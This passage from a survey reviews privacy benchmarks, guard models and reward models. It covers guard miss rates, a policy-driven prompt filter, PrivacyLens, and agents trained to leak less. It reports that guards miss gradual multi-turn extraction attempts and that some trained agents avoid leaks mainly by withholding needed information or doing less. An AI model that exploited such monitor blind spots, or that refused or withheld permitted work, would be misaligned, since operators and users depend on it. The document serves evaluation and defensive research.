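The per-category results from Liu and colleagues include four related to privacy. Their table gives the percentage of unsafe queries that models failed to flag. The average covers seven models: four released guards, one general model and two small guards that the researchers fine-tuned.

| Category | Llama-Guard-3-8B | ShieldGemma-9B | Granite-Guardian-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average of seven |
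|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personally identifying information (FinancialRisk) | 23 | 27 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Confidential disclosure (FinancialRisk) | 61 | 74 | 27 | 30 | 54 |
| Personal privacy (Do-Not-Answer) | 62 | 75 | 8 | 41 | 46 |
| Sensitive information of organizations and governments (Do-Not-Answer) | 87 | 90 | 35 | 46 | 70 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to overlap with the training taxonomy. MLCommons and AEGIS2.0 both have a category for personal data, but neither has one for a company's or a government's secrets. The comparison with the general model supports this explanation. Llama-Guard-3-8B's miss rate is 10 points higher than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's on personally identifying information and 31 points higher on confidential disclosure. On Do-Not-Answer, the gap is 21 points for personal privacy and 41 for organizations' information.

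Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though. The personal privacy queries in Do-Not-Answer are about individuals' private information, which the training taxonomies cover, yet the models missed 46% of them. Granite-Guardian missed only 8%, so it is possible to catch most of them.

Confidentiality is probably also harder to recognize from a question alone. A question about a company's quarterly revenue may be a request for inside information the day before the results come out, but it is harmless the day after. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly put 49 safe queries under confidential disclosure and only one under personally identifying information, so it caught more of the confidential queries partly because it flagged more queries as confidential. Liu and colleagues tested only users' queries, so none of these figures measures what an assistant reveals.

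### One leak policy on four models

An operator can write the missing category into a policy. Park, Kim and Shim (2026) tested this in *PolicyGuard* with a filter for coding agents. The filter is unrelated to PolicyGuard-4B, a guard for web agents. Before a developer's prompt reaches the coding agent, the filter uses a language model to decide whether to allow it, block it or send it for review. The policy is a 106-line text file with 12 worked examples and eight categories, including passwords, customers' confidential data and attempts to manipulate the filter.

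Park and colleagues wrote and corrected the policy on one part of their 2,000 synthetic prompts. They then froze it and ran it once on 927 others, of which 368 were sensitive. They used the same policy file with four models. The counts in the last four rows are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Model | Instructions | Sensitive prompts missed (of 368) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 559) |
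|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | full policy | 13 | 17 |
| Ministral 8B | full policy | 38 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | full policy | 50 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | full policy | 132 | 82 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | one line, no policy | 147 | 9 |

The policy text matters, since the same guard missed 147 sensitive prompts without it and 13 with it. But it doesn't work equally well with every model. Llama 3.1 8B with all 106 lines missed nearly as many sensitive prompts as gpt-oss-safeguard with a single line, and it blocked far more harmless ones. Park and colleagues' abstract reports that 86.4% to 96.5% of sensitive prompts were stopped "across four different LLMs", a range that excludes Llama's 64.1%.

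An operator who changes models can therefore keep the policy file but has to test it again. Model size isn't a good guide, because Ministral and Llama both have 8 billion parameters. The researchers apparently corrected the policy using gpt-oss-safeguard's mistakes, so the wording may suit that model best. *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark of assistants in group conversations, reports a similar result for written privacy procedures, which reduced leaks overall but worked less well on smaller models.

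The filter's job is easier than judging Maria's assistant because the sender is always a developer and the recipient is always the coding agent. A list of information types can therefore settle most cases. The filter's 13 misses were often cases where a list isn't enough. Four were business data with no "confidential" marking, and two were partial details that identify someone only in combination.

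### PrivacyLens

PrivacyLens (Shao et al., 2024) also varies the recipients and settings. Each of its 493 scenarios starts from a privacy norm, which the benchmark expands into a short story and then into a record of an agent's tool calls. According to *AgentCIScope* (2026), PrivacyLens tests a model by asking it questions about the norm and by having it take a single next action. Models often answer the questions correctly but still leak the information.

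A language model checks each action for leaks. *PrivAct* (2026) reports that the benchmark's designers compared this judge with four people on 153 pairs of an action and a sensitive item, and found that it was right 92% of the time. That is good, but the scenario already specifies which items are sensitive, so the judge only has to find them in the text. These checks don't test the harder task of deciding whether a disclosure is proper.

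*Privacy in Action* (2025) found that, without extra measures, GPT-4o leaked private information on PrivacyLens 33% of the time and Qwen3-14B 38%. Making the models work through the information flows before acting cut these rates to 8% and 16%.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) used PrivacyLens as an unseen test. The researchers trained agents on a general safety dataset to make a plan, check it for risks, and then act or refuse. The reward came from a language model that compared complete records of attempts at the same task and picked the safer one. An agent that does nothing cannot leak anything, so the researchers also measured an adjusted leak rate that accounts for whether the action was helpful.

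| Agent | Leak rate | Adjusted leak rate | Helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Phi-4, before | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Phi-4, after | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

Qwen2.5 leaked less and became slightly more helpful, which is real transfer. Phi-4's leak rate fell by the same amount, but its adjusted leak rate hardly changed, so most of its gain seems to come from doing less. The topic was also partly familiar, because the check that the agents learned to run covers the handling of sensitive data. The experiment tests the acting agent, so it provides little evidence about whether a separate guard would notice the leaks.

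Tests that check only an agent's final action probably miss many leaks. *AgentSCOPE* (2026) tracked information through every stage of an agent's work, and across seven models most improper flows happened at intermediate steps. Judges can also miss subtle leaks in the material they review. In *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, the judge matched the majority view of three people 88% of the time, and most of its errors were missed leaks.

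### Guards given a privacy rule

Das and Fioretto ran one of the few direct tests of a released guard model on contextual privacy. They gave Llama Guard 4 a directive stating which information each role may receive, then tested it in an insurance scenario where some requests were legitimate and others sought information the asker shouldn't have. On single requests, it flagged every attack but also 76% of the legitimate requests. In 20-turn conversations, it missed 65% of the attacks and flagged every harmless conversation.

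Llama Guard did worse than chance on the conversations, possibly because it looks for open mentions of personal data. Legitimate users ask directly for what they need, while attackers approach it gradually, so a guard like that would flag the wrong people. The conversation test was small, with apparently about 40 attacks, and the researchers were comparing Llama Guard with their own filter, but the errors are too large for either fact to explain them.

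Three other studies tested guards on privacy without this kind of role-by-role rule:

- Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, ran 19 guards on examples based on the GDPR, the European data protection law. Recall ranged from zero for two of the guards to 90% for WildGuard, but WildGuard's F1 of 66 is what a guard would get by flagging everything if half the examples are unsafe. MD-Judge 2 had the highest F1, at 82. Llama Guard's recall rose from 10% in the first version to 60% in version 2, then fell to 25% in the 8B model of version 3 and 3% in version 4.
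- *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) tested whether models reveal where a photo was taken. Llama Guard 4 labeled every photo and prompt safe, at all levels of risk.
- Nakka, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyEvalClaw*, asked people whether 350 chatbot replies disclosed the personal information that an attacker had requested. The majority vote of 12 guards agreed with them 51% of the time, the best guard 69%, and the best general model 80%. Always answering "disclosed" would have scored 62%.

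The guards in the last study may have rated whether a reply was harmful, while the people rated whether it disclosed private information. A reply can be harmful without disclosing anything. The difference would still be a problem for an operator who relies on a guard's general "unsafe" label to catch leaks.

### Reward models trained on people's judgments

Tamber and colleagues ran the most direct test of reward models. They generated 1,350 scenarios in which an agent has to send a message or take a similar action, with two responses to each. The 599 annotators marked whether each response leaked sensitive information, whether it omitted something the task needed, and which of the two they preferred.

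Three small general models, used as reward models without training, predicted the annotators' preference only 43% to 52% of the time. After training on these judgments, they reached 77% to 83% on 200 new scenarios. Two annotators agreed 78% of the time, so there may not be much room to improve. The test scenarios came from the same process as the training ones, so this is better evidence that a reward model can learn privacy norms than that it can extend them to new settings.

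The researchers then trained agents with two kinds of reward. One came from the trained reward model, and the other came from an untrained model that could read the annotators' labels and comments on earlier responses to the same scenario. Each cell gives the percentage of responses that leaked, followed by the percentage that omitted something the task needed.

| Agent | Before training | Trained reward model | Judge with annotators' notes |
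|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63 / 49 | 35 / 60 | 41 / 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75 / 41 | 47 / 59 | 41 / 49 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 56 / 53 | 28 / 62 | 29 / 51 |

All three agents trained with the reward model leaked much less but left out more of what the recipient needed. Tamber and colleagues had excluded the omission labels from the reward model's training because there were too few of them, so this is close to an experiment on a missing harm category. The comparison isn't clean, because withholding information is also the easiest way to avoid a leak, and the two rewards differ in other ways. But training with the judge that had access to the omission labels cut leaks without raising omissions nearly as much.

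Larger models also need the annotators' notes. Four judges from Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5.5, agreed only moderately on what counted as a leak, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.47. When the prompt included the notes, the average rose to 0.71. The annotators, all fluent English speakers recruited through one website, had an agreement of 0.56 on leaks. Tamber and colleagues point out that some of this disagreement is legitimate, so a reward that averages it out won't match any particular user's idea of what is private.
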